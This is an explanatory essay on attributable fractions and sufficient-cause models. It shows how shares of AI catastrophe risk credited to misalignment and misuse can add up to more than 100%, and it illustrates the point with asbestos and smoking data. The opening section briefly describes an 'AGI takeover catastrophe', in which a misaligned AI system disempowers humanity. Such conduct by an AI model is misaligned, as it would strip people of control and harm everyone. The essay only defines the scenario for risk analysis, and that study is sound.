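# Attributable fractions for AI catastrophe: what it means to give each interacting cause a share of the risk

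## What are component causes, sufficient causes and attributable fractions?

An attributable fraction is the share of an outcome's cases, or of its probability, that would be absent without a given factor. Epidemiologists began calculating these fractions around 1950 to work out how much lung cancer is due to smoking. They have since calculated them for air pollution, blood pressure and many other exposures. Claims about the dangers of artificial intelligence can also be stated as attributable fractions.

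Suppose one person says that misalignment (roughly, an AI system's pursuit of aims that nobody meant it to have) accounts for 60% of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and another says that misuse (people's deliberate use of AI to do harm) accounts for 50%. Both can be right, even though the shares add up to 110%, because some of the risk may depend on both factors at once. Understanding these claims requires an account of causes that work only in combination and a definition of "accounts for" that can be used in calculations, and epidemiology provides both.

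### The terms of the dispute

An AI catastrophe is civilisational-scale harm in which AI plays a needed part. The threshold varies between papers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses the vaguer threshold of "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be catastrophic by Grey and Segerie's definition but, if civilisation recovered, not existential. The share of catastrophic risk that involves misuse may therefore differ from the share of existential risk that does, and two people who quote percentages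 without a threshold may be talking about different outcomes.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues narrow this to cases where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and they classify harm the system did not foresee as "mistakes". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes any propensity of an AI to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of society as a whole.

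Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Shah and colleagues add that the user acts against the developer's intent, which, read literally, excludes a developer that uses its own system against everybody else. That case is close to the main concern of *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), which discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as future AI that outdoes humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. The paper distinguishes an "AGI takeover catastrophe", in which a misaligned system disempowers humanity, from an "AGI misuse catastrophe", in which the people who control an obedient system use it to subjugate everyone else. Someone who counts a developer's coup as misuse will attribute a larger share of the risk to misuse than someone who does not, even if they agree about every fact.

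Structural risk is the remaining category. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argued that the usual division into misuse and accidents left out some dangers, such as AI's potential to destabilise nuclear deterrence. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that could not have been prevented just by one person acting differently, or by one system being better aligned or better guarded. Bengio and colleagues discuss some of these risks under the name "systemic risks".

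None of these authors presents the categories as separate parts of the risk. Shah and colleagues say their areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and Grey and Segerie expect most real-world AI risks to combine several factors. Epidemiologists have a model in which such combinations are the normal case.

### Causes that come in sets

Older definitions of a cause in epidemiology considered one factor at a time. The *Educational note* on types of causes traces the first of them to Abraham Lilienfeld, who in 1957 proposed calling a factor a cause of a disease if less exposure to it means less of the disease. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman proposed a more general account, in which causes come in sets and a set produces disease only when it is complete.

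*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) begins with a light switch, which illustrates the model. The light comes on only if the switch is in the right position, the circuit has power, the wiring is good and the bulb works. If any of these conditions is missing, turning the switch does nothing. People single out the switch as the cause because the light comes on as soon as they turn it. The switch is usually the last condition to fall into place, and people tend not to notice the others until one fails.

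In Rothman's terms, each of the four is a component cause, a factor that helps to complete at least one sufficient cause but is not enough alone. The four together are a sufficient cause, which is a minimal set of component causes that bring about the outcome. "Minimal" means that the outcome would not happen if any one factor were left out, which is the test *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* gives. The lampshade is not in the set, because the light would come on without it. Once the set is complete, the outcome inevitably follows, and for a disease Rothman and Greenland treat completion of the set as the moment of onset.

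The components need not act at the same time. An electrician may have done the wiring decades before anyone touched the switch. Rothman and Greenland describe a person whose head injury permanently disturbs their balance, and who many years later falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice both belong to the causal mechanism, perhaps along with the person's shoes, a strong wind and the lack of a handrail. A component can also be an absence, like the missing handrail.

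Rothman drew each sufficient cause as a circle cut into slices, one for each component, and epidemiologists call these drawings causal pies. They are easy to misread because they look like pie charts, in which a wider slice stands for a larger share. The width of a slice in a causal pie means nothing, because a sufficient cause has no effect until all its components are present.

We can rarely list every slice of a pie. Smoking causes lung cancer, but not in every smoker, so something else must complete the pie in those who fall ill, such as a genetic susceptibility or some earlier experience. Rothman and Greenland say that most, and sometimes all, of the components of biological effects are unknown. The usual solution is to add a slice marked U for whatever else the mechanism needs, so that the pie can represent a sufficient cause even when nobody knows all its components. In the lighting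 example, U might stand for a fuse the householder doesn't know about. A pie for an AI catastrophe would also need a U slice, and we can say little about what belongs in it because there are no past AI catastrophes to examine.

Most outcomes also have more than one pie. A battery lamp can light the same room without mains power, so "the room is lit" has at least two sufficient causes. One consists of the switch, mains power, wiring, ceiling bulb and U₁, and the other consists of the lamp, charged batteries and U₂. Rothman and Greenland sketch three pies for a single disease and point out that a component may appear in one, two or all three. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* sets out five, in which the presence of an exposure, E, helps to complete one pie and its absence helps to complete another.

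Mains power is neither necessary for a lit room (the battery lamp will do) nor sufficient for one (the bulb may have gone). It is still a cause, and when the lamp's batteries are flat, the room can't be lit without it. Most of the causes that epidemiologists have identified are like this, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie called such causes INUS conditions. Blocking one prevents the cases that depend on it but not the others, and this can be done without knowing the other causes in the pie.

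A necessary cause is a slice found in every causal pie for the outcome. The standard example is the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* explains that it belongs to every pie for the disease but never makes up a whole pie by itself, and that overcrowding or alcohol may be among the components that complete one. AI is likewise in every pie for an AI catastrophe, but only by definition. Whether misalignment or misuse is also in every pie is an empirical question.

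### From pies to percentages

The pies describe mechanisms, and a percentage needs something more. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of methods in epidemiology, says that the sufficient-cause model answers the question "why does it happen?", while the counterfactual way of thinking about causes answers "what if?". The attributable fraction is a what-if quantity. It compares the probability of the outcome as things stand with its probability if one factor were absent:

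AF = [P(C) − P(C without X)] / P(C)

Here P(C) is the probability of outcome C in the actual world, and P(C without X) is its probability in a world without factor X. A necessary cause has an attributable fraction of 100%, because no pie can be complete without it and P(C without X) is therefore zero. A factor has an attributable fraction of zero if removing it would not change the probability of C.

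With case counts instead of probabilities, the formula is (O − E)/O, where O is the number of cases observed and E is the number expected without the exposure. *Population attributable fraction* (Mansournia and Altman, 2018) illustrates it with one of the earliest uses. The epidemiologist Richard Doll estimated that 1,875 of 11,189 lung cancer deaths in England and Wales would have occurred even if nobody had smoked. The attributable fraction is therefore 9,314/11,189, or 83%.

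E is the difficult number, because nobody can observe a country in which the same people never smoked. In 1953 Morton Levin published a formula that gets round this with two quantities that are often available:

AF = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Here p is the proportion of the population exposed to the factor, and RR is the relative risk, which is the risk of the disease among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. The formula follows from the definition. If unexposed people have risk B, exposed people have risk RR × B, and the average over the whole population is B[1 + p(RR − 1)]. Without the exposure, everyone would have risk B, so the average would fall by B × p(RR − 1). The attributable fraction is this fall divided by the original average, so B cancels.

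Rosen (2013), in *An Intuitive Approach to Understanding the Attributable Fraction of Disease*, works through an example with an imaginary disease. In a population of 400 people, 100 smoke. Each year the disease affects 10% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. That makes 10 cases among the smokers and 15 among the other 300 people, or 25 in all. If nobody smoked, the 5% rate would apply to everyone and there would be 20 cases. Smoking therefore accounts for 5 of the 25 cases, or 20%. Levin's formula, with p = 0.25 and RR = 2, gives 0.25/1.25, which is also 20%.

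Smokers make up 10 of those 25 cases, or 40%, but the attributable fraction is only 20%, because half of the smokers who fell ill would have done so without smoking. Similarly, a catastrophe in which an AI system was misaligned counts towards the misalignment fraction only if it would not have happened without the misalignment.

The attributable fraction also changes with the population. Rosen applied the same relative risk for lung cancer, 13.7, to the proportions of men who smoked in several countries. The attributable fraction was 55.7% in Cameroon, where 9.9% of men smoked, and 89.0% in Greece, where 63.6% did. The calculation assumes that smoking is equally harmful to smokers in both countries, so the difference comes only from how many men smoke. Rothman and Greenland point out that a factor acting by the same mechanism has a stronger effect where the other component causes it needs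 are more common. An attributable fraction therefore applies to a particular population at a particular time. If misalignment does harm only in combination with, say, weak security, its share of the risk can fall because security improved, even with no progress on alignment.

*Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) shows that Levin's shortcut in general matches the definition only when there is no confounding, that is, when exposed and unexposed people would have had the same risk without the exposure. In the paper's invented example, people with high blood pressure also tend to be less active, and inactivity raises the risk of disease by itself. Removing high blood pressure would cut the disease from 15% of the population to 12%, a true fraction of 20%, but Levin's formula gives 18.4%. Mansournia and Altman add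 that both the definition and the shortcut assume that removing the exposure leaves the other risk factors unchanged. People who give up smoking may also drink less, and then it is no longer clear what the smoking fraction measures.

There is no population of worlds from which to estimate p or RR for AI catastrophe, so Levin's formula cannot be used. The definition still applies, but with judgement in place of data. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Someone who attributes 60% of the risk to misalignment is claiming that the probability would be 4% in a world without misalignment. Someone who attributes 50% to misuse is claiming that it would be 5% in a world without misuse, which may still contain misaligned systems. These claims compare the actual world with different alternatives, so the share for misuse is not limited to the 40% that seems to remain after the first claim.

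## In what sense is one of several needed factors a cause?

An attributable fraction presupposes that the factor is a cause, even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the outcome, as with mains power and a lit room. Mackie (1965) argued in *Causes and Conditions* that much of what people ordinarily call a cause is of this kind, and he gave an account of what such causes are.

### The house fire

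Mackie imagined experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. He suggested they mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was present and was enough to start the fire, and that no other such set was present. The experts know that the short circuit wasn't sufficient by itself, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good automatic sprinkler in the right spot. They also know that it wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have set the house alight too.

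Let A be the short circuit, B the flammable material near it and C the sprinkler. Let D be an overturned stove and E a curtain beside it. If the house could catch fire in only these two ways, then it burns if and only if this is true:

(A and B and not-C) or (D and E)

Mackie's own formula has the same form but leaves the list of alternatives open. The short circuit is an INUS condition, short for "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". Each term has a counterpart in Rothman's causal pies, which came 11 years later.

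| Term | In the house fire | In a causal pie |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | A alone does not start a fire | One slice is not a whole pie |
| Necessary part | B and not-C do not start a fire without A | The pie is incomplete without the slice |
| Unnecessary | D and E can start a fire instead | The outcome has other pies |
| Sufficient | A, B and not-C together start a fire | A complete pie produces the outcome |

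Mackie admitted that "necessary" is slightly too strong here. A dropped cigarette could have taken A's place and started the same fire with the same flammable material. He only needed A to be non-redundant, meaning that the rest of the set is not enough without it.

*Unraveling Causality* equates component causes with INUS conditions, which is close but not exact. Mackie's strict definition of an INUS condition requires the outcome to have at least one other sufficient set. If a disease had only one sufficient set, the factors in it would be component causes but not INUS conditions. Mackie covered such cases by calling such factors "at least" INUS conditions.

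The experts can be right about the short circuit without being able to list everything else in the set. Mackie compared this to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who it is. He also showed how an observation can provide such knowledge, using blue litmus paper that turns red when dipped in a liquid. Before the dipping, no pie for turning red was complete. If nothing else relevant changed, any pie without the dipping as a slice is still incomplete afterwards. Since the paper turned red, some pie is now complete, and the dipping must be in it. The observer can leave all the other slices under U.

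Controlled experiments rely on the same reasoning. The weak point of this reasoning is the assumption that nothing else changed, since an unnoticed factor might have arrived with the dipping. Each repetition of the experiment makes it less plausible that such a coincidence happened every time.

### Why nobody blames the oxygen

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) includes oxygen among the conditions in its version of the house fire example. The fire needed oxygen as much as the short circuit, but we would not accept an investigator's report that oxygen caused it.

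Mackie explained the difference with what he called a causal field, the range of cases people have in mind when they ask for a cause. They want to know what separates the cases in that range where something happened from the cases where it didn't. For the house fire, the field is the history of the house, and the question is why the house caught fire on that day and not on other days. Oxygen was there every day, so it can't be the answer.

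A different field can give a different answer. Mackie borrowed the example of a man with skin cancer. Recent exposure to radiation may explain why he developed it now and not earlier. It can't explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, and the cause of that difference may be something in his constitution. Oxygen can also be "the cause" of a fire in the right field. If engineers keep a chamber full of nitrogen and a fire starts after a leak lets in air, they will blame the leak.

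Mackie thought it was generally arbitrary whether to treat a feature as part of the field or as a possible cause, as long as nobody did both at once. He also thought it arbitrary to call one slice of a complete pie the main cause and another a secondary one. Rothman's 1976 definition of a cause, which the *Educational note* quotes, also gives no factor priority, since it covers anything that "initiates or permits" the events leading to the effect.

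The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that the line between causes and "mere conditions" is often a matter of fact rather than arbitrary, as Lipton recounts in *Causation outside law*. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, takes up the same distinction using the probability of sufficiency, which is roughly the chance that introducing a factor would produce the outcome in a case where both are absent. Striking a match has a high probability of sufficiency for fire because oxygen is nearly always present, while supplying oxygen has a low one because a match is seldom being struck at the time. On this measure, the difference between a cause and a background condition is factual, but it depends on how common the other needed factors are, which varies from place to place.

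The attributable fraction does not depend on whether people call a factor a cause or a background condition. Oxygen is necessary for house fires, so its fraction is 100%. The fraction for short circuits is much smaller, because many fires start in other ways. A factor that people dismiss as background can therefore have a larger attributable fraction than the one they call the cause. It can also be practical to remove. Some server rooms, for example, have fire systems that lower the oxygen level.

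### The factory hooters

Mackie's account has a more serious problem, which he raised himself in a 1974 book. Every day at five o'clock a factory hooter sounds in Manchester, and a moment later workers in London stop work. The Londoners stop because of their own hooters, not the one in Manchester. By Mackie's definition, however, the Manchester hooter seems to be one of the causes of their stopping.

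In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the Manchester hooter sounds either because it is five o'clock and the mechanism works, or because some fault sets it off at another time. So if it sounds and there is no fault, it must be five o'clock. If it is five o'clock and the London hooters are in order, the Londoners stop work. Three conditions are therefore jointly sufficient for the Londoners to stop work: the Manchester hooter sounds, there is no fault, and the London hooters are in order. The last two are not enough without the first, because it might be three in the afternoon. The sounding of the Manchester hooter is thus a non-redundant part of a sufficient set.

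Epidemiologists often meet this problem. Nicotine stains on the fingers are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both, and someone could build a similar "sufficient set" around the stains. Such a set can even reverse cause and effect. *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) gives the example of a sound that occurs when and only when somebody blows a particular whistle. The sound guarantees that somebody blew the whistle, but it did not cause them to blow it.

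To tell a cause from something that merely accompanies an effect, we can ask what would happen if someone interfered. If someone silenced the Manchester hooter at five o'clock, the Londoners would still go home. If someone had prevented the short circuit, the house would not have burned. A pie should therefore describe what would happen under such changes, as well as which events regularly occur together.

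Mackie had already linked necessity to claims of this kind in 1965, but he treated them as shortened arguments from general regularities. That doesn't solve the problem, because the same regularities let one argue from a silent hooter with a working mechanism that it is not yet five, and so that the Londoners are still at work. In 1974 he added a requirement of causal priority. As a first approximation, one event is causally prior to another if an agent could have prevented the second by preventing the first. His final version dropped the agent and required a time at which the cause was already fixed and the effect was not. He did not think this analysis succeeded. Strevens (2007) notes in *Mackie Remixed* that Mackie admitted the solution would fail in a completely deterministic world.

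Strevens proposes that the conditions in the set must be causally sufficient for the effect. Each must be something that influenced the effect, a causal law through which it did so, or a background condition that the law needs in order to operate. This excludes the Manchester hooter, which had no influence on anyone in London. But Strevens has to take causal influence as given, whereas Mackie wanted to explain causation by regularities alone. Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May tried to preserve Mackie's aim by removing any set that the other sets make redundant. If the Manchester hooter sounds and has no fault, it must be five o'clock, so the set containing the hooter adds nothing to the set containing the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this solution requires each effect to have at least two alternative causes.

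Epidemiologists want to prevent disease and can leave the ultimate nature of causation to others, so they have less reason to worry about this drawback. *General Theory for Interactions in Sufficient Cause Models with Dichotomous Exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) defines a sufficient cause counterfactually, as a set of factors that would be followed by the outcome under any intervention that put the whole set in place. Making the Manchester hooter sound at three o'clock would not send the Londoners home, so the hooter does not meet this definition. Its attributable fraction is also zero.

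### Different pies, same outcomes

If pies must agree with the answers to what-if questions, one might hope that the answers would reveal the pies. In general they don't.

The inference works in the other direction. Someone who knew all the pies for a disease, and which background slices a person had, could work out whether that person would fall ill under every combination of exposures. Statisticians call these results the person's potential outcomes. But different pies can produce the same potential outcomes. Take a person who would fall ill if exposed to A, to B or to both, and would stay well if exposed to neither. There are at least two explanations:

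- **Separate pies.** One pie contains A and a background slice U₁, and another contains B and U₂. The person has both background slices.
- **A shared pie.** One pie contains A, B and V₁. A second contains A, the absence of B and V₂. A third contains B, the absence of A and V₃. The person has all three background slices.

| Exposure | Complete with separate pies | Complete with a shared pie | Outcome |
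|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A + U₁, and also B + U₂ | A + B + V₁ | Ill |
| A only | A + U₁ | A + not-B + V₂ | Ill |
| B only | B + U₂ | B + not-A + V₃ | Ill |
| Neither | None | None | Well |

Both explanations give the same outcome in every row. But when the person is exposed to both factors, A and B act through separate mechanisms in one explanation and through a single mechanism in the other. An experiment that only varied A and B and recorded who fell ill could not distinguish the two explanations in this person.

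The shared pie meets the rule that a sufficient cause must be minimal, even though this person would fall ill from A without B. Other people may have V₁ but neither V₂ nor V₃, and A would do nothing to them unless B were also present, so the pie needs both slices.

With three factors, the ambiguity can arise without any background slices. VanderWeele and Richardson describe an individual in whom either X₂ or X₃ alone produces the outcome, but the two together produce it only if X₁ is also present. To cover the case where all three are present, one set of pies pairs X₁ with X₂ and another pairs X₁ with X₃. Both sets fit every potential outcome, and every pie in them is minimal.

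There are more possible combinations of pies than patterns of outcomes. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, describe how Sander Greenland and Charles Poole worked this out for two exposures. A person can respond to the exposures in 16 ways, because each of the four combinations of exposures leads to either illness or health. There are nine types of pie, because a pie can require each exposure to be present, require it to be absent, or not depend on it. A person may be susceptible to any selection of the nine, so there are 512 possible selections but only 16 patterns. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* concludes that the pie model matters more for clarifying concepts than for drawing inferences from data.

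Some patterns of outcomes do show that two factors share a pie. Suppose a person would fall ill from A and B together but stay well with either alone. Then some pie is complete when both are present. If that pie did not contain B, it would also be complete with A alone, and the person would fall ill. The same argument applies to A, so the pie must contain both. VanderWeele and Richardson call this a "sufficient cause interaction", meaning that every set of pies that fits the outcomes has a pie containing both factors.

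Researchers can observe only one potential outcome for each person, the one for the exposures that person actually had, so they have to compare groups. VanderWeele and Richardson use a study of 215 patients with bladder cancer and 191 people without it, which recorded smoking and variants of two genes. Compared with non-smokers who had neither variant of interest, smokers with neither variant had 2.8 times the odds of bladder cancer, smokers with just one had 2.6 or 3.4 times the odds depending on the variant, and smokers with both had 6.3 times the odds. Non-smokers with both variants had only 1.3 times the odds. The higher odds for smokers with both variants suggest there may be a pie with all three slices, but the 95% confidence interval for the 6.3 estimate runs from 2.0 to 20.3. VanderWeele and Robins also warn that a statistical interaction between two causes doesn't necessarily reflect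 a mechanism that involves both.

Calculating an attributable fraction requires less knowledge than this, because the fraction depends only on outcomes. The separate pies and the shared pie in the table give A the same fraction in any population of such people, so an epidemiologist can calculate it without knowing which explanation is right.

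## Why can the shares of interacting causes add up to more than 100%?

Attributable fractions depend only on outcomes, so four risks are enough to calculate them for two causes: the risk with neither cause, with each alone, and with both. Pearce and Greenland give illustrative risks of lung cancer from asbestos and smoking, assuming no confounding.

| Exposure | Lung cancers per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
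| Neither | 1 |
| Asbestos only | 5 |
| Smoking only | 10 |
| Both | 35 |

Suppose 1,000 smokers have also worked with asbestos, and 35 of them get lung cancer. If they had worked with asbestos but never smoked, 5 would have fallen ill, so smoking accounts for 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%. If they had smoked but never worked with asbestos, 10 would have fallen ill, so asbestos accounts for 25 of the 35, or 71%. The two shares add up to 157%. (Pearce and Greenland's manuscript gives 61% for asbestos and 147% for the total, which are arithmetic errors.) Yet avoiding both exposures would have prevented only 34 of the 35 cases, or 97%.

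We can find the source of the extra 60 percentage points by sorting the cases by which exposures they needed. One person in 1,000 falls ill without either exposure. Asbestos alone adds 4 cases per 1,000 and smoking alone adds 9, so if the two never interacted, we would expect 14 cases per 1,000 people with both. There are 35, and the other 21 needed both exposures.

| What the case needed | Cases | Prevented if nobody smoked | Prevented if nobody worked with asbestos | Prevented if nobody did either |
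|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asbestos | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Smoking | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Both | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| All cases | 35 | 30 | 25 | 34 |

Adding the share for smoking to the share for asbestos counts those 21 cases twice, because removing either exposure would prevent them.

The 97% is a joint attributable fraction, the share of cases that would be absent if several factors were removed together. It can't exceed 100%, because it compares the actual world with a single alternative. The 86% and the 71% are single fractions, each comparing the actual world with a different alternative, so their sum can exceed 100%.

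For two causes, A and B, the gap between the sum and the joint fraction is:

AF(A) + AF(B) − AF(A and B together) = (R_AB − R_A − R_B + R_0) / R_AB

R_AB is the risk with both causes, R_A and R_B are the risks with only A and only B, and R_0 is the risk with neither. In the example, the right-hand side is (35 − 5 − 10 + 1)/35 = 21/35, or 60%. It is positive whenever the two causes together add more risk than the sum of what each adds alone, an effect epidemiologists often call synergy.

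The figure of 21 depends on an assumption that Pearce and Greenland state, that no one who would fall ill from asbestos alone would also fall ill from smoking alone. If the 4 people whom asbestos alone would make ill were instead among the 9 whom smoking alone would make ill, only 9 people, not 13, would fall ill from a single exposure, and 25 of the 35 cases would have needed both. The four risks in the first table and the figures of 86%, 71% and 97% would stay the same. So 21 is the minimum number of cases that needed both.

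### The insulation workers

Pearce and Greenland's numbers resemble a real finding. In 1979 E. Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman published death rates for insulation workers, who were exposed to asbestos on the job. The researchers had enrolled all 17,800 men who belonged to the insulation workers' union in the United States and Canada on 1 January 1967, and had asked them about their smoking. By the end of 1976, 2,271 of the men had died, as the same researchers reported in *Latency of Asbestos Disease among Insulation Workers in the United States*.

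For comparison, the researchers used more than 73,000 similar men who had not worked with asbestos, drawn from an American Cancer Society study of a million people. They chose white men who were not farmers, had no more than a high school education and had worked around dust, fumes, chemicals or the like. The Cancer Society had followed its men in earlier years, so the researchers raised the comparison rates to match the national rise in lung cancer since then.

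Virginia Commonwealth University reproduces the results on its teaching page *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking and/or Occupational Exposure*. A man-year is one man followed for one year.

| Group | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years |
|---|---|
| Comparison men who never smoked | 11 |
| Insulation workers who never smoked | 58 |
| Comparison men who smoked | 123 |
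| Insulation workers who smoked | 602 |

If the insulation workers who smoked had never smoked, their rate would have been 58 instead of 602, a fall of 90%. Without asbestos it would have been 123, a fall of 80%. The two shares add up to 170%, while the joint fraction is 98%. This assumes that the comparison men show what would have happened to the insulation workers in other circumstances, which careful matching makes plausible but can't guarantee.

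*Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) breaks down the same result in terms of relative risk. Insulation workers who smoked had about 53 times the risk of men with neither exposure. The background risk accounts for 1 of that 53, smoking for 10, asbestos for 4, and the two together for the remaining 38. Klebe and colleagues say that the 38 cannot be divided between the two causes.

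The biology helps to explain why. Nobody fully understands how smoke and asbestos interact, but there are several likely mechanisms. Carcinogens in smoke can stick to asbestos fibres, which then carry them into lung cells. Smoke also makes it harder for the lungs to clear the fibres out. If a fibre carries a smoke carcinogen into a cell and the cell's DNA is damaged as a result, it is hard to see what it would mean for the fibre to have done 40% of the damage.

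Later studies mostly found a weaker interaction. Steven Markowitz and colleagues compared 2,377 North American insulation workers with 54,243 other blue-collar men, using smoking data from the early 1980s and deaths up to 2008. They analyzed workers with asbestosis, lung scarring caused by asbestos, separately from those without it. A 2015 meta-analysis, *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, pooled 17 studies. The relative risks from these studies imply the following shares among people with both exposures.

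| Evidence | Relative risks: asbestos, smoking, both | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share | Sum | Joint fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | 5.2, 10.9, 53.2 | 90% | 80% | 170% | 98% |
| Markowitz and colleagues, with asbestosis | 7.4, 10.3, 36.8 | 80% | 72% | 152% | 97% |
| Markowitz and colleagues, without asbestosis | 3.6, 10.3, 14.4 | 75% | 28% | 103% | 93% |
| Pooled case-control studies | 1.7, 5.7, 8.7 | 80% | 35% | 116% | 89% |
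| Pooled cohort studies | 2.7, 6.4, 8.9 | 69% | 28% | 97% | 89% |

(The sums come from unrounded shares. The case-control studies report odds ratios, which are close to relative risks when a disease is rare.)

In the pooled cohort studies, the shares of the two causes add up to 97%, even though the causes seem to interact. About 11% of the cases would have happened without either exposure, so the joint fraction is 89%. The interaction accounts for the difference between 97% and 89%, so the sum should be compared with the joint fraction rather than with 100%.

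That gap is small enough to be in doubt. The meta-analysis also gives a synergy index, which divides the extra risk from both exposures together by the sum of the extra risks from each alone. An index of 1 means no synergy. The index was 1.11 for the cohort studies (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.28) and 1.44 for the case-control studies (1.26 to 1.77). The death rates from Hammond and colleagues imply an index of about 3.7.

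Researchers still disagree about the size of the interaction. Klebe and colleagues think the evidence best fits a multiplicative model, in which asbestos multiplies a person's risk by the same factor whether or not they smoke. They cite a pooled analysis of 14 case-control studies, with 17,705 cases, that found no departure from this model in men. The 2015 meta-analysis found no multiplicative effect. Another review, *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking*, describes less-than-multiplicative synergy in a British cohort and no synergy in a cohort of Quebec miners. But *Synergy between asbestos and smoking on lung cancer risks* (1999) covered 12 studies, and in all of them the combined effect of the two exposures exceeded the sum of their separate effects.

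Most of this evidence points to some synergy, which may depend on the dose. Markowitz and colleagues found a large interaction only in men with asbestosis, which Klebe and colleagues regard as mainly a sign of heavy exposure. At the other extreme, *Mortality from Pleural and Lung Cancer in Railway Maintenance Workers* describes men exposed to asbestos between 1960 and 1979 who have so far had about as many lung cancer deaths as their smoking would predict, so asbestos's share of those deaths would be close to zero.

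Under the multiplicative model, there is a shortcut to the joint fraction. Removing a factor always leaves the same proportion of the remaining cases, so we can multiply the proportions left over:

AF(A and B together) = 1 − [1 − AF(A)] × [1 − AF(B)]

For the insulation workers who smoked, this gives 1 − 0.10 × 0.20, or 98%, which matches the direct calculation. In a whole population, the shortcut also requires that people with one exposure be no more likely than other people to have the second exposure.

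### A workforce and a country

The shares so far are for people with both exposures. A health ministry would usually want each exposure's share of all lung cancers in a country, which depends on how common each exposure is, as in Rosen's comparison of Cameroon and Greece. The table below shows three invented populations in which each combination of exposures carries the same risk as in Pearce and Greenland's example.

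| Population | Smoking's share | Asbestos's share | Sum | Joint fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A workforce in which everyone has both exposures | 86% | 71% | 157% | 97% |
| A shipyard town in which half the people smoke and half have worked with asbestos | 76% | 57% | 133% | 92% |
| A country in which 40% smoke and 2% have worked with asbestos | 78% | 5% | 83% | 79% |

In the town and the country, smoking is as common among people who have worked with asbestos as among those who haven't. If the town has 4,000 people, 1,000 have each combination of exposures, so it has 35 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 51 cases. If nobody had smoked, 2,000 people would have had the asbestos-only risk and 2,000 the background risk, giving 10 + 2 = 12 cases. Smoking therefore accounts for 39 of the 51 cases.

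Asbestos's share falls from 71% in the workforce to 5% in the country. The sum of the shares also falls, from 157% to 83%, because few people in the country have both exposures, and therefore few cases depend on both.

The share in a population is the proportion of cases with the exposure multiplied by the attributable fraction among those cases. In the country, 7% of people with lung cancer had worked with asbestos, and 73% of those cases would not have happened without it. Multiplying the two gives 5%. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, writes the rule as:

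AF = p_d × (RR − 1)/RR

Here p_d is the proportion of cases with the exposure and RR is the relative risk after adjustment for confounding. If 30% of cases have an exposure that triples the risk, the share is 0.3 × 2/3 = 20%, and if the exposure doubles the risk it is 15%. (Krieger prints 80% and 45% for these two examples, which doesn't follow from her formula.)

If nobody has both exposures, no case can need both, so the single shares add up to the joint fraction. An example in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* seems to contradict this. One exposure doubles the cancer risk of 20% of the population, and another triples the risk of a different 30%. Applying Levin's formula to each exposure separately gives shares of 17% and 37.5%, a total of 54%, while the joint fraction is 44%.

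The example misapplies the formula by assuming that everyone without the first exposure has the background risk, when 30% of the population have three times that risk because of the other exposure. If we set the background risk to 1, the population's average risk is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.8. Removing the first exposure lowers the average by 0.2, and removing the second lowers it by 0.6. The correct shares are 0.2/1.8 and 0.6/1.8, or 11% and 33%, which add up to 44%.

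### What the sum measures

The sum of single shares isn't meaningless. A factor is a but-for cause of a case if that case would not have occurred without it. Suppose we list k factors and none of them ever protects anyone, so that removing a factor never creates a new case. Then removing factor 1 prevents exactly the cases of which it is a but-for cause. If there are n₁ such cases out of N, its attributable fraction is n₁/N. The same is true of every other factor on the list, so:

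AF₁ + AF₂ + … + AF_k = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_k) / N

The numerator on the right counts each case once for each of its listed but-for causes. The sum of the single shares is therefore the average number of listed but-for causes per case.

In the first example, 21 cases have two but-for causes, 13 have one and 1 has none. That makes 42 + 13 = 55 but-for causes for 35 cases, or 1.57 per case, so the shares add up to 157%. The rule also holds if 25 of the cases needed both exposures, because 5 cases then have one but-for cause, 5 have none, and the total is still 55.

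The shares of k factors can add up to anything from zero to k times 100%. For example, the inherited disorder phenylketonuria can cause intellectual disability, but only in people who have a faulty gene for processing phenylalanine and who eat phenylalanine, which is found in most foods that contain protein. The gene and the diet are both necessary, so each accounts for 100% of the disability, and their shares add up to 200%, the maximum for two factors.

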